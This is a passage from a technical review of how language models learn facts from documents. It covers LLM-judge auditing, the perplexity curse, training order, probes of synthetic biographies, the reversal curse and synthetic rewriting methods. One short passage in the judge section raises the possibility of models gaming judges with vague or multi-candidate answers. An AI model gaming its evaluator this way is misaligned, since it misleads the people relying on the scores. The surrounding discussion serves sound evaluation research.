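| No exact match, judge rejected | 311,324 | 135 | 0 | 0 |

About 95.5% of the accepted answers in the sample were right, which gives 0.955 × 2,887 ≈ 2,757 in the whole group. Adding the 669 exact matches makes 3,426 correct answers, so exact match identified 19.5% of them. For the other types of question, it identified 18.6% for manufacturers, 35.0% for authors and 39.6% for record labels.

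These percentages probably make exact match look worse than it would in an ordinary test. The three models produced over a million answers to the spouse questions, but the groups in the table add up to only about 315,000, so the audit seems to count each distinct wording once, however often a model used it. A rare variant of a name then counts as much as the usual form, which is more likely to match the reference.

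The estimate of zero correct answers among the 311,324 rejections rests on a sample of 135, so the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. That would be over 6,000 answers, more than all the correct answers that the audit found. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that the judge probably missed a few, but a rate of 2% is unlikely because their samples for the other three types of question also contained no wrongful rejections.

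Chance agreement can make a scoring method look better than it is. Exact match gave the right verdict on 99.1% of the spouse answers, because almost all were wrong and it rejected them, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.32. Norman and colleagues found a similar problem with all 21 of their judges. On one widely used benchmark, raw agreement with people exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points.

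### How to audit a judge

A tester can carry out a similar check on a smaller scale:

1. Sample the judge's acceptances and rejections separately. Do this for each model and each stage of training, because a change in answer style can change the judge's error rate.
2. Have two people label the answers without seeing the verdicts or knowing which model wrote them.
3. Weight the results by the size of each group.
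4. Report the rates of wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection, along with kappa.
5. Repeat the judging and swap the order of the reference and the answer. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at a temperature of 0, with caching off so that the software doesn't simply return a stored verdict.
6. Compare the verdicts with those of a judge from another developer.

The labels can then correct the accuracy figure. Suppose the judge accepts a share *J* of all answers, a share *u* of its acceptances are wrong, and a share *v* of its rejections are actually correct. The estimated accuracy is

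$$A = J(1-u) + (1-J)v$$

In *Beyond Case Law*, *J* is 0.621, *u* is about 0.014 and *v* is about 0.285, which together reproduce the human figure of 72.0%. Even a modest *v* matters when the judge rejects most answers, as it will in a hard closed-book test.

Comparing judges can reveal unstable verdicts, but it cannot replace human labels. Calderon and colleagues graded their answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that GPT-5 gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Most disagreements concerned answers that one judge had labelled partly correct or unattempted, which the score leaves out. This is good evidence that their results don't depend on the choice of judge. But two judges given the same incomplete reference answer can both reject a correct answer.

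*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes the majority verdict of three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A majority vote can cancel out one judge's mistakes but not those that all three share. The benchmark's developers found some gaps in their reference answers when many of the tested models gave the same valid synonym that was not on the list. Searching for such gaps among answers marked wrong that several models share takes little effort, but only human readers can then tell a missing synonym from a common misconception.

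*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that its judge was about 92% accurate on short answers from 50 test samples. A sample this small leaves considerable uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. With an error rate near 8%, the judge's mistakes alone could produce a difference of two or three points between models if they affect one model more than the other.

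There is also little evidence about how judges score models that have learned to exploit them. Chandak and colleagues did not test models that give vague answers or list several candidates in the hope that one will pass. It helps to have an explicit rule that a response must give one specific answer, and to report a string metric next to the judge's score.

### When exact match is enough

Exact match works well when a correct answer has only one reasonable form. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, used GPT-5 as its judge and checked it against fixed rules on questions with whole-number answers. The two methods agreed 99.31% of the time, but the rules could extract a final answer from only 74.1% of the responses. The hard part of scoring numeric answers is often finding them in the response, so evaluators should ask for the number alone or specify where to put it.

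Templated biographies also suit exact match, because their questions have short answers in a fixed form. When Jiang and colleagues tested Llama-2 on invented biographies with the text in the prompt, it scored 95.2% by exact match and 95.4% by containment. After training on the biographies, it scored 29.6% and 29.8% closed-book. The metrics differed much more on 93 film questions that users had asked Google, where the instruction-tuned model scored 21.5% by exact match and 30.1% by containment.

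A tester can check whether exact match is enough by reading a random sample of the answers it rejects. If nearly all of them are wrong, a judge would add work and a new source of error without changing the result. Otherwise, the tester can accept the exact matches and send only the remaining answers to a judge, as Gekhman and colleagues did, because an answer that matches a sound reference is rarely wrong.

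## How large the gap is in models trained on known documents

In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) reported an early direct measurement of the gap. They used BART, which learns by restoring masked text, so they measured absorption by the share of masked answers it could restore instead of by perplexity.

### BART and the SQuAD passages

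The documents were Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, which includes questions about each passage. In a sample of 1,000 of its test questions, about 1% had a paraphrase in the training set, compared with around 30% in the three datasets that Lewis and colleagues examined.

The experiment had four steps:

1. BART trained on the passages with 30% of the tokens masked at random.
2. The researchers masked the answers to the questions and had BART restore them. A restored answer counted only if the words after it were also right, up to the next gap or for ten tokens.
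3. BART trained on question–answer pairs about most of the passages.
4. It then answered questions about the remaining passages, which it had seen in step 1 but had never been asked about.

With all 20,000 or so passages, BART restored only 2.7% of the answers, against 2.2% before training. Wang and colleagues therefore turned to subsets small enough for it to learn. People judged the answers to the questions:

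| Passages | Test questions | Masked answers restored | Questions correct without step 1 | Questions correct with step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 87.3% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| 160 | 93 | 72.6% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| 547 | 306 | 66.3% | 4.9% | 6.9% |

The 30% in the first row is three questions out of ten, too few to show much. In the larger subsets, training on the passages added only two correct answers out of 93 and six out of 306. The paper's text gives the last figure as 6.7%, but that is the token F1 score from the next column of its table. It can't be a share of 306 questions, since 20 correct answers would be 6.5% and 21 would be 6.9%.

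The comparison is slightly uneven. BART restored answers in all the passages but answered questions only about the test passages, and the text on both sides of a masked answer helps the model restore it. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of roughly ten to one.

More seriously, question training damaged BART's ability to restore the passages. Afterwards it restored only 2.8%, 10.9% and 2.4% of the answers in the three subsets. Either it had lost the facts or it had started writing short answers whatever the input. To separate the two tasks, the researchers labelled each input as a passage or a question. With labels, BART still restored 51.4% of the answers in the 160-passage subset after question training, down from 79.6%. It had evidently kept much of what seemed lost in that subset, but the labels helped far less in the other two.

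This labelled run also gives a fairer comparison, because both scores come from the same model after question training. The model restored 51.4% of the masked answers and answered 10.8% of the questions correctly, so damage from question training cannot explain the whole gap.

Wang and colleagues then trained BART to write out the relevant passage before answering. Without labels, this raised accuracy from 6.5% to 20.4% in the 160-passage subset and from 6.9% to 11.8% in the 547-passage one. BART had previously answered "20th century" when asked in which century the Normans gained a separate identity. When it recited first, it wrote a sentence placing this in the first half of the 10th century and then answered "10th". The prompt contained only the question, so the extra correct answers came from BART's weights, and at least some of its earlier mistakes were recall failures.

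### The perplexity curse

BART is small, and Jiang and colleagues wanted to know whether a larger model with broader pretraining would do better. They trained Llama-2 on the opening sections of the 256 film articles in the Wiki2023 test set. The 7-billion-parameter model made ten passes over the articles and the 70-billion one made five. The exact-match scores were:

| Stage | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
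|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, before training | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Closed-book, after training on the documents | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Closed-book, after documents and then instruction-tuning | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| With the document in the prompt, before training | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Training lowered perplexity on the articles to about 1, yet even the larger model got more than half of the questions wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this the "perplexity curse". Training on the articles closed 29% of the gap between the smaller model's starting score and its score when given the article, and 40% of the same gap for the larger model.

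Instruction-tuning added less than it appears to in the table. The instruction-tuned models had also trained on the 1,720 other film articles. When the researchers left those articles out, the smaller model scored 27.1%, no better than with document training alone. Adding the articles without their questions didn't help either (26.9%). With roughly 1,260 test questions, differences of two or three points could partly be chance. The larger model gained 4.7 points from the full procedure, but the researchers ran these checks only on the smaller one.

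Accuracy rose consistently as perplexity approached 1, so the word "curse" does not mean that low perplexity is useless or harmful. Jiang and colleagues conclude that learning facts requires reducing the loss on all tokens almost to zero, whereas doing this when training general skills leads to overfitting. One reason facts require it may be the dilution described earlier, since the fact tokens can keep a high loss until perplexity is very close to 1.

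Runs of the 7-billion-parameter model that had all reached a perplexity of 1 still differed in accuracy. Those with more passes or a higher learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) usually answered more questions correctly, except at the highest rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, which led to overfitting. Jiang and colleagues suggest that more aggressive training makes a model less likely to rely on misleading patterns in the documents. Alternatively, the runs may have differed in their loss on fact tokens, which rounding perplexity to 1 can hide. Reporting the loss on answer tokens inside the documents would help tell these explanations apart.

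In either case, someone who stops training as soon as perplexity rounds to 1 may stop too early. But training longer can also weaken the model's older knowledge. Its accuracy on Natural Questions, which the researchers used to check that knowledge, fell as it learned the new articles.

### Training on questions before documents

Jiang and colleagues also reversed the usual order by training on questions before documents, a method they call pre-instruction-tuning. The model first trains on questions about the 1,720 other films, in most versions along with the articles that answer them, and then on the 256 test articles.

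| Training order | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All documents, then questions (the usual order) | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Questions, then test articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Questions, then their articles, then test articles | 32.5% | 54.6% |
| Questions, their articles and test articles all mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Questions mixed with their articles, then test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| Questions, then questions mixed with their articles, then test articles | 48.1% | – |

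Training the smaller model on questions alone helped little. It made large gains when it trained on questions together with the articles that answer them. Training on the questions first and the articles afterward worked less well, probably because the model forgot some of what it had learned from the questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell from almost perfect to 30% after it trained on the articles.

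The order also mattered within the mixture. When the model trained on all three copies of a film's questions next to all three copies of its article, it scored 38.2% with the questions first and 27.2% with the article first. When the researchers spread the copies over three passes, the scores were much closer, at 45.9% and 43.2%. This is probably because, from the second pass onwards, the model had already trained on the questions before each copy of the article in either order.

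Two further ablations, experiments that change one part of the method at a time, test simpler explanations. One tests whether the usual order scores badly because the model forgets the test articles while it trains on questions. Mixing the test articles into the question stage gave a score of 30.2%, almost the same as before, so forgetting does not seem to explain the low score.

The other explanation is that questions merely teach the model which tokens are important. To test this, they trained on the documents with full weight on tokens that appear in answers and half weight on the rest. Answer containment rose only from 31.6% to 32.7%, and ROUGE-L fell slightly. Halving the other weights is a mild change, so much stronger weighting could still have an effect, but the result makes weighting an unlikely explanation for a gain of 15 points or more.

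The method also works without practice on film questions. When the training questions and articles covered other subjects, the smaller model scored 36.9% on the films, compared with 23.6% for the usual order. That gain of 13.3 points is close to the 15.1 points it gained with film questions.

### Better storage or better elicitation?

Training on questions first might help by making the model better at retrieving facts from its weights, which would be improved elicitation, or by changing how it stores facts from the documents it trains on later.

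The usual order gives 30.3%, while mixing the same questions with the same articles before the test articles gives 45.4%. The benefit doesn't seem to be only a general skill at answering questions. If it were, the usual order should work at least as well, because the facts would already be in the weights and the skill would be fresh. Forgetting doesn't explain the difference either. When the mixing comes first, the model trains last on the plain text of the test articles, and the main change is its state when it reaches them. The most natural reading is that the model then stores the same sentences differently. For example, it may connect Jennifer Lame with the title *Oppenheimer* and not only with the words just before her name.

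One weakness of the argument is that the usual order included only one pass over the questions, against three in the new method, although Jiang and colleagues found that more passes usually made the usual order worse. Another is that a model's weights don't divide neatly into stored facts and a mechanism for reading them, and closed-book accuracy depends on both. The results show that earlier training affects how many questions a model can answer about a document it is later trained on, but not that the model trained in the usual order lacks the facts it fails to give, since a different form of elicitation might bring them out.

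### A replication with three models

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Tuning*, report both perplexity and closed-book accuracy for other documents and models. They used the first paragraphs of new Wikipedia pages, and the main biography test has 127 paragraphs and 663 questions. A separate language model checked whether each answer and the reference answer implied each other.

They compared the two training orders with a method of their own, also called Self-Tuning. It adds exercises made automatically from the training documents, such as filling in blanks or writing out a text from its title. The model sees the test documents only as plain text. Its results on biographies were:

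| Training | Llama-2 7B: perplexity | Accuracy | Mistral 7B: perplexity | Accuracy | Qwen2 7B: perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.41 | 4.7% | 8.45 | 6.6% | 12.41 | 4.2% |
| Documents, then questions | 6.83 | 6.9% | 2.84 | 16.4% | 2.77 | 11.3% |
| Questions with their documents, then test documents | 2.08 | 14.0% | 1.42 | 26.9% | 1.97 | 11.4% |
| Self-Tuning | 1.11 | 37.3% | 1.08 | 41.6% | 1.14 | 31.8% |

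Qwen2 was tested on a newer set of biographies, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. Even with the best method and a perplexity of around 1.1, all three models failed more than half of the questions. Llama-2 answered 55.2% of them correctly when the document was in the prompt, so faulty questions and strict scoring explain only some of the failures.

Accuracy again differed between sets of documents with similar perplexities. After Self-Tuning, Llama-2 had a perplexity of 1.11 on biographies, 1.13 on pages about mixed subjects and 1.10 on pages about films. It answered 37% of the questions on biographies, but only about 22% on each of the other two sets.

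Accuracy also kept rising after perplexity had levelled off. In a longer run, perplexity was almost 1 within three passes, but exact match peaked at the 25th pass, about five points above the untrained model's score with the document in the prompt. The gap had not necessarily closed, because exact match missed many of the untrained model's correct answers, which were worded differently from the references. With the document, that model scored 31.8% by exact match but 55.2% by the more lenient measure.

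The study doesn't fully repeat the central test of the perplexity curse. After only five passes of training on the plain biographies alone, Llama-2 still had a perplexity of 7.28, so its low accuracy of 6.3% is unsurprising.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the gap narrows greatly when researchers change the training text, but there is little sign that newer models learn much more from plain documents. Most of this evidence is indirect because the main results report accuracy on questions but not perplexity on the documents.

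*How2Everything* (2026) reports document perplexity for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. A late stage of their training included a set of web documents between zero and ten times. Perplexity fell from 10.4 to 1.4 for the smaller model and from 8.0 to 1.2 for the larger. Their scores for writing out the how-to procedures in those documents improved only modestly and unevenly. This resembles the perplexity curse, but the task isn't question answering. A model may already be able to describe a reasonable way to do many of these things, in which case memorising one web page would add little.

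For factual questions, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia documents that answer 3,449 deliberately difficult questions. A judge scored the answers:

| Training text | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated question–answer pairs | 47.9% |
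| Study material that a model planned and wrote for each document | 66.3% |

The original model scored 65.9% with the documents in its prompt, so by that comparison the best training closed the gap entirely. But a 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 90.6% with the documents, which suggests that many of the remaining errors were not due to faulty questions. In the best run, the prompt for the study material also described the kind of test that would follow, though leaving this out lowered the score only to 63.3%. Llama's pretraining data probably included these Wikipedia pages, and some of the improvement may therefore come from better recall of facts the model had already encoded.

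The method took about four billion words of generated text. Adding 16 times as many Wikipedia documents lowered accuracy substantially, but Lin and colleagues recovered the loss by raising the learning rate and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on generated texts about 200 passages from SQuAD, which was also the source of BART's passages. They then asked it 974 questions. Accuracy was 58.2% with five generated texts per passage and 70.7% with 27. BART scored 6.5% after training on 160 passages, but the two studies used different models, training text and scoring. SQuAD has also been public since 2016, so Qwen may already have been trained on the passages, or even the questions.

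Varied text has the same advantage in smaller collections. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained the chat version of Llama-2 7B on 117 news articles and asked it 468 questions. Two passes over the plain articles brought modest gains, and adding varied rewrites brought much larger ones. They remark that a model shouldn't need 20 versions of a small piece of information to learn it.

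Varying the input can help even without new text. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) replaced random tokens in the model's input but left the tokens it had to predict unchanged, so the model never received exactly the same input twice. Across four collections, plain document training raised Mistral 7B's average accuracy from 13.8% to 17.6%, while training with the random replacements raised it to 27.7%. The plain result may understate what longer training could achieve, because the researchers stopped training early and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

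In the same study, during plain training on descriptions of 24 invented companies, the loss on question–answer pairs was lowest within the first seven passes and then climbed sharply. This result and the steady gains in accuracy that Jiang and colleagues found could both be true, because the average loss after a question can rise even as accuracy improves. Tracking the document loss, the answer-token loss after the question and closed-book accuracy over the same run would settle the apparent conflict.

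The models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models of 2026. Training on rewrites also complicates the comparison, because a model can learn the facts without learning the document's wording. It might then answer most of the questions but still have a fairly high perplexity on the source text.

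## Why memorised text may not yield answers

Llama-2's results on the film articles do not show what causes the gap. Real articles differ in many ways at once, and it is hard to know what relevant knowledge a pretrained model already has. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided both problems by inventing their documents and training small models on them from scratch.

### A hundred thousand invented people

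They gave each of 100,000 invented people a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. The employer's city depends on the employer, but they chose the other five attributes at random, so a model can't work out any of those five from the others.

A program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing every sentence from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and its fifth sentence is "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms." The full name appears only in the first sentence. In the basic version each person has one biography, and the six facts always come in the same order.

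The main experiment had three steps:

1. A model with 124 million parameters, similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, made 540 passes over all the biographies.
2. It trained on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"
3. It answered the same six questions about each person in the other half. Only exact matches counted.

After the first step, the model predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. After the second, it could answer almost every question about the people in the training half, but it averaged 9.7% on the test half. More than half of that came from birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time. Guessing may explain some of the rest, since a model that always answered "New York" would get 13.7% of the employers' cities right.

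A model more than five times as large still scored close to zero after 1,350 passes. Allen-Zhu and Li also froze the original weights during question training and adjusted only a small added set. This helped only slightly, so the model had not simply forgotten the biographies while learning to answer questions.

Changing the biographies made far more difference:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the test half |
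|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. But putting them in a single random order didn't help, presumably because each person's biography still appeared in only one form.

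Training the model on the biographies and half of the questions together from the start also worked. The model answered 86.6% of the remaining questions, even with one biography per person. Questions made up 80% of that training text, far more than in ordinary pretraining. Jiang and colleagues similarly found gains from training on questions before documents.

### Reading the employer from the model's internal state

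To find out how the model stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li examined its hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes at each token and uses to predict the next one. Their probe worked as follows:

1. They froze the model after it had trained on the biographies, before any question training.
2. They ran biographies through it and recorded the last layer's hidden state just before each of the six attributes.
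3. They trained a linear classifier, which can only compute weighted sums of those numbers, to predict an attribute such as the employer. They also allowed a small adjustment to the way the model represents its input tokens.
4. They compared the classifier's accuracy at the six positions.

If the classifier can identify the employer straight after the name, the model has linked the two. With one standard biography per person, the classifier could not do this. Its accuracy on the first token of the employer was 1.2% just before the birth city, 1.3% before the university and 2.4% before the field of study, compared with 1.5% for always choosing the most common token. Just before the employer itself, accuracy was 99.5%.

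With five varied and reordered biographies, the classifier was 99.9% accurate from the first position, when the model had read the name but none of the attributes.

A second probe gave the model only the person's name. Across versions of the biographies, this probe's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on the questions. A linear classifier could miss facts stored in a more complicated form, but allowing small changes inside the model did not noticeably improve the first probe's results.

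### How the model can predict the text without using the name

The probes suggest that the model trained on single biographies predicts the employer from the facts that come before it. Birth date and birth city together uniquely identify more than 99% of the 100,000 people, because 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities make 13.4 million combinations. A model can therefore learn that the person born in Princeton on 2 October 1996 works for Meta without learning that Anya Briar Forger does.

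Both rules predict the biography equally well. Inside the text, the loss on the employer is

$$-\log P(\text{Meta} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study}) \approx 0$$

The question supplies only the name:

$$-\log P(\text{Meta} \mid \text{name, request for the employer})$$

If the model can narrow the answer only to the 263 employers in the data, this second loss is about ln 263, or 5.6. Perplexity on the biography includes the first loss but not the second, so it can reach 1 even when the model fails the question. Answer-token loss measured inside the biography also leaves out the second loss.

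This also explains why the model did best on birth dates. In the standard order, the birth date comes first, so the name is the only personal detail before it, just as it is in a question. Reordering puts each of the other facts first in some biographies. A model that relied on the birth date to predict the employer would then do badly whenever the employer came first, while the name would let it predict the employer in every version.

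With ordinary documents, a tester can look for the same dependence by scoring paraphrased sentences without the rest of the article. If the loss on the answer is much higher than in the original, the model may be relying on the surrounding text or the exact wording.

### The reversal curse

The order of the text can limit a model even when a question includes everything the original sentence said before the answer's position was reached in reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always put the name first, and others always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings that kept the same order. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, then answered new prompts in both directions:

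| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The score of 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name.

Berglund and colleagues trained models on facts that put a name before its description, then tested them in reverse. They gave each model the description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no detectable difference in any of 12 runs across four model sizes. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help. But models could reverse a fact when the original sentence was in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference.

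Next-token training may explain why a model can recall a fact in one direction but not the other. A sentence that gives a name and then a description trains the model to predict the description from the name. The loss on that sentence doesn't directly reward predicting the name from the description. A model that correctly answers "Who edited Oppenheimer?" may therefore give a wrong answer to "Which film about a physicist did Jennifer Lame edit?"

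The biography questions all give the name and ask for an attribute, which is the same order as in the text. The extra context made these questions hard, and varied text that sometimes put each fact first solved that problem. Varied wording did not help with reversed questions because every version kept the same order.

Later work has found ways to train the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train a model on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and report much better results on reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compare training methods that mask words and have the model restore them. These methods work only if the model has to predict the entity that answers the reversed question. Even then, their probes suggest that the model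 stores the two directions as separate entries, which is a good reason to score them separately.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real facts. It could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities they asked about but, given the parent's name, identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. GPT-4's training data are unknown, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

### How well small models represent pretrained ones

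The biography models answered almost no questions correctly when trained without varied text, but Llama-2 answered more than a quarter of the film questions correctly after training on one version of each article. Llama-2's earlier pretraining seems to have partly made up for the lack of variation.

In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li started with people who each had a single biography with its sentences in random order, on whom accuracy was 4.4%. They added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and trained the model to answer questions about only the added people. Accuracy on the original group rose to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. The model had apparently learned from the added group to attach facts to names, and then did the same for everyone. Ordinary pretraining data describe many famous people and films in many ways, so a pretrained model may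 already do this. However, adding text from Wikipedia and books instead of more biographies didn't fix the low accuracy.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process during training. They used similar biographies, reworded each time, and measured the loss on attributes in wordings the model had not seen. Their baseline was the calculated loss of a model that knew how common each attribute was but nothing about individuals. The model quickly reached this baseline, stayed on a plateau there, and only then began to learn about particular people. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

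Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. During the plateau, the model increasingly attended to the name when predicting an attribute. Until it does so, an error on "Meta" does little to change how the model represents "Anya Briar Forger". When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. A large pretrained model has presumably already passed this stage, which could help it learn a new fact from less varied text.

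That advantage has a drawback. When training moved on to new people, their model lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this.

Other work shows that facts memorised exactly can still be usable. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on invented pairs, such as a person and their mother, with a meaningless symbol between the two names. After 20 passes, the model correctly answered 36% of ordinary prompts about these pairs. The researchers then trained it for one pass on a single meaningful prompt, using half of the pairs, and accuracy on the other half reached 76%. They found similar improvements in eight models with up to 14 billion parameters.

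In these pairs, only the symbol separates the name from the answer. The model has no birth date or university to rely on instead, so it has to link the two names to memorise the pair. The result fits the biography experiments and suggests that the context a model relies on matters more than whether it has memorised the text.

Varied wording also matters less in some pretrained models. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, trained OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the models' cutoff. Paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion parameters, but mainly when the batch (the set of texts a model processes before each weight update) was small. With small batches, models trained repeatedly on the same document improved for about 20 repetitions and then got sharply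 worse. Paraphrases delayed this decline. Larger batches contained more unrelated text, which seemed to have the same effect, and at a batch size of 256, training on the original documents worked almost as well as training on paraphrases.

Lee and colleagues use batch size to reconcile two earlier results. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 and found large gains from varied text, while *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* used batches of 2,048 and found that paraphrases made learning worse. Batch size is a plausible explanation, but the two studies also differed in their models, documents and tests. It also doesn't fully explain the biography results, where the models memorised the text and the probes found the facts attached to the wrong cues.

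The small models are therefore good evidence that this mechanism exists, but they don't reliably show how often it causes failures in large models. A document's appearing in only one form is not enough reason to expect near-zero accuracy from a pretrained model.

### Rewriting documents before training

If one version of a document leaves its facts tied to their surroundings, developers can rewrite it before training. Lee and colleagues compared paraphrases with what they call auxiliary views, which present the same content as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a series of questions and answers. In one experiment, they resumed the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 with its original settings and a batch size of 1,024. They gave every version the same number of tokens about the documents:

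| Training text | Log-probability of missing words | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% |
| Original documents | −10.00 | 37.2% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% |

The middle column shows how well each model predicted the missing last words of statements closely based on sentences in the documents, with numbers closer to zero meaning better prediction. The model trained only on auxiliary views predicted these words less well than the one trained on the originals, yet it answered more questions correctly. This is the reverse of the usual gap, and a tester who compared the two models by how well they predicted the source wording would choose the one that answered fewer questions correctly. All the gains are small, though, after only 100 training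 steps.

The auxiliary views contained the target phrases less often than the originals did, so repetition of the answers doesn't explain the result. The views also didn't need to come from a strong model, since those from 11 different generator setups gave similar accuracy.

Active Reading, the method behind Lin and colleagues' 66.3% on difficult Wikipedia questions, varies the training text further. A model first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as building a timeline or linking a fact to something familiar, and then writes a new text for each. On questions about company financial reports, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 3.9% to 66.2%, compared with 18.4% from repeating the original reports and 43.9% from paraphrasing them. Active Reading still fell well short of the 84.7% that the original model scored with the right report in the prompt.

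Lin and colleagues checked whether Active Reading worked better simply because its texts stated more of the answers. For 100 of the Wikipedia questions, generated question–answer pairs covered slightly more answers than the Active Reading texts but led to lower accuracy. The Active Reading texts were more varied in wording, which the researchers think explains their advantage. They also applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, up from 7.3% and above the 17.1% scored by Llama 3.1 405B.

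Synthetic continued pretraining is designed for small collections of documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) finds ordinary continued pretraining ineffective on such collections and generates a larger, more varied corpus from them. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on 265 fictional stories: paraphrasing the stories, writing about relationships between the people and things in them, Active Reading, and generating questions with explained answers. Accuracy levelled off for every method as the amount of generated text grew, and it stayed below the accuracy of retrieval, in which software finds relevant excerpts and adds them to the prompt.

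Training on an equal mix of generated questions and Active Reading texts worked better. Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.0% on multiple-choice questions without access to the stories, compared with about 65% for retrieval. Asking the generator to focus each text on a particular question raised the score to about 68%. Questions about unrelated medical records also helped when mixed with texts about the stories, though less than questions about the stories did. Han and colleagues conclude that training on questions teaches the model a general way of recalling facts, as well as the facts in the questions. The best results took 700 million generated tokens, over 400 times the length of the stories.

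Rewriting can also lose facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, found that models asked to rewrite a passage tend to keep its main points and leave out minor names, entries in lists and tables, and exact dates. In articles with at least 100 facts, WRAP, a common rewriting method, covered 61.2% of the facts. Their own method, which extracts the facts first and then writes texts about each one, covered 82.5%.

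They then trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 on 20 billion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia. Accuracy rose from 23.1% to 29.8% on PopQA, compared with 25.7% for WRAP, but only from 3.6% to 5.6% on SimpleQA. Coverage probably matters more here than in Lin and colleagues' main experiment, which generated far more text per document. Either way, a tester who trains on rewrites should check that they still contain the answers, because a wrong answer may only mean that the rewriting dropped the fact.

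Varied text can also help facts survive later training. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if training had repeated a single statement of each fact, and 46% if it had used 24 varied examples per fact. These examples included questions and consequences of the fact, so the gain didn't come from rewording alone.

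In a separate test, the model retained an earlier fact better when the researchers taught later facts with varied examples, which raised accuracy on the earlier fact by 37.6 points. How they had taught the earlier fact made no clear difference.

O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact. Across three runs with repeated statements, they found 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact once all the facts had been added. In the median case, the sentence kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned the fact.

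## Testing whether a wrong answer was stored but not recalled

As O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest, a wrong closed-book answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights. A tester who sees only the model's outputs can check whether the fact is there by giving the model help, such as the original passage, a list of possible answers, time to reason or the first token of the answer. If the model then answers correctly, it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. But the help could also lead a model that never learned the fact to the right answer.

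### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues designed WikiProfile to separate missing facts from recall failures. Each of its 2,150 facts links two items in a Wikipedia passage, such as the band Love and Money and its bassist, Bobby Paterson. Six open-ended tasks test each fact:

| Task | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The passage, cut off after "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
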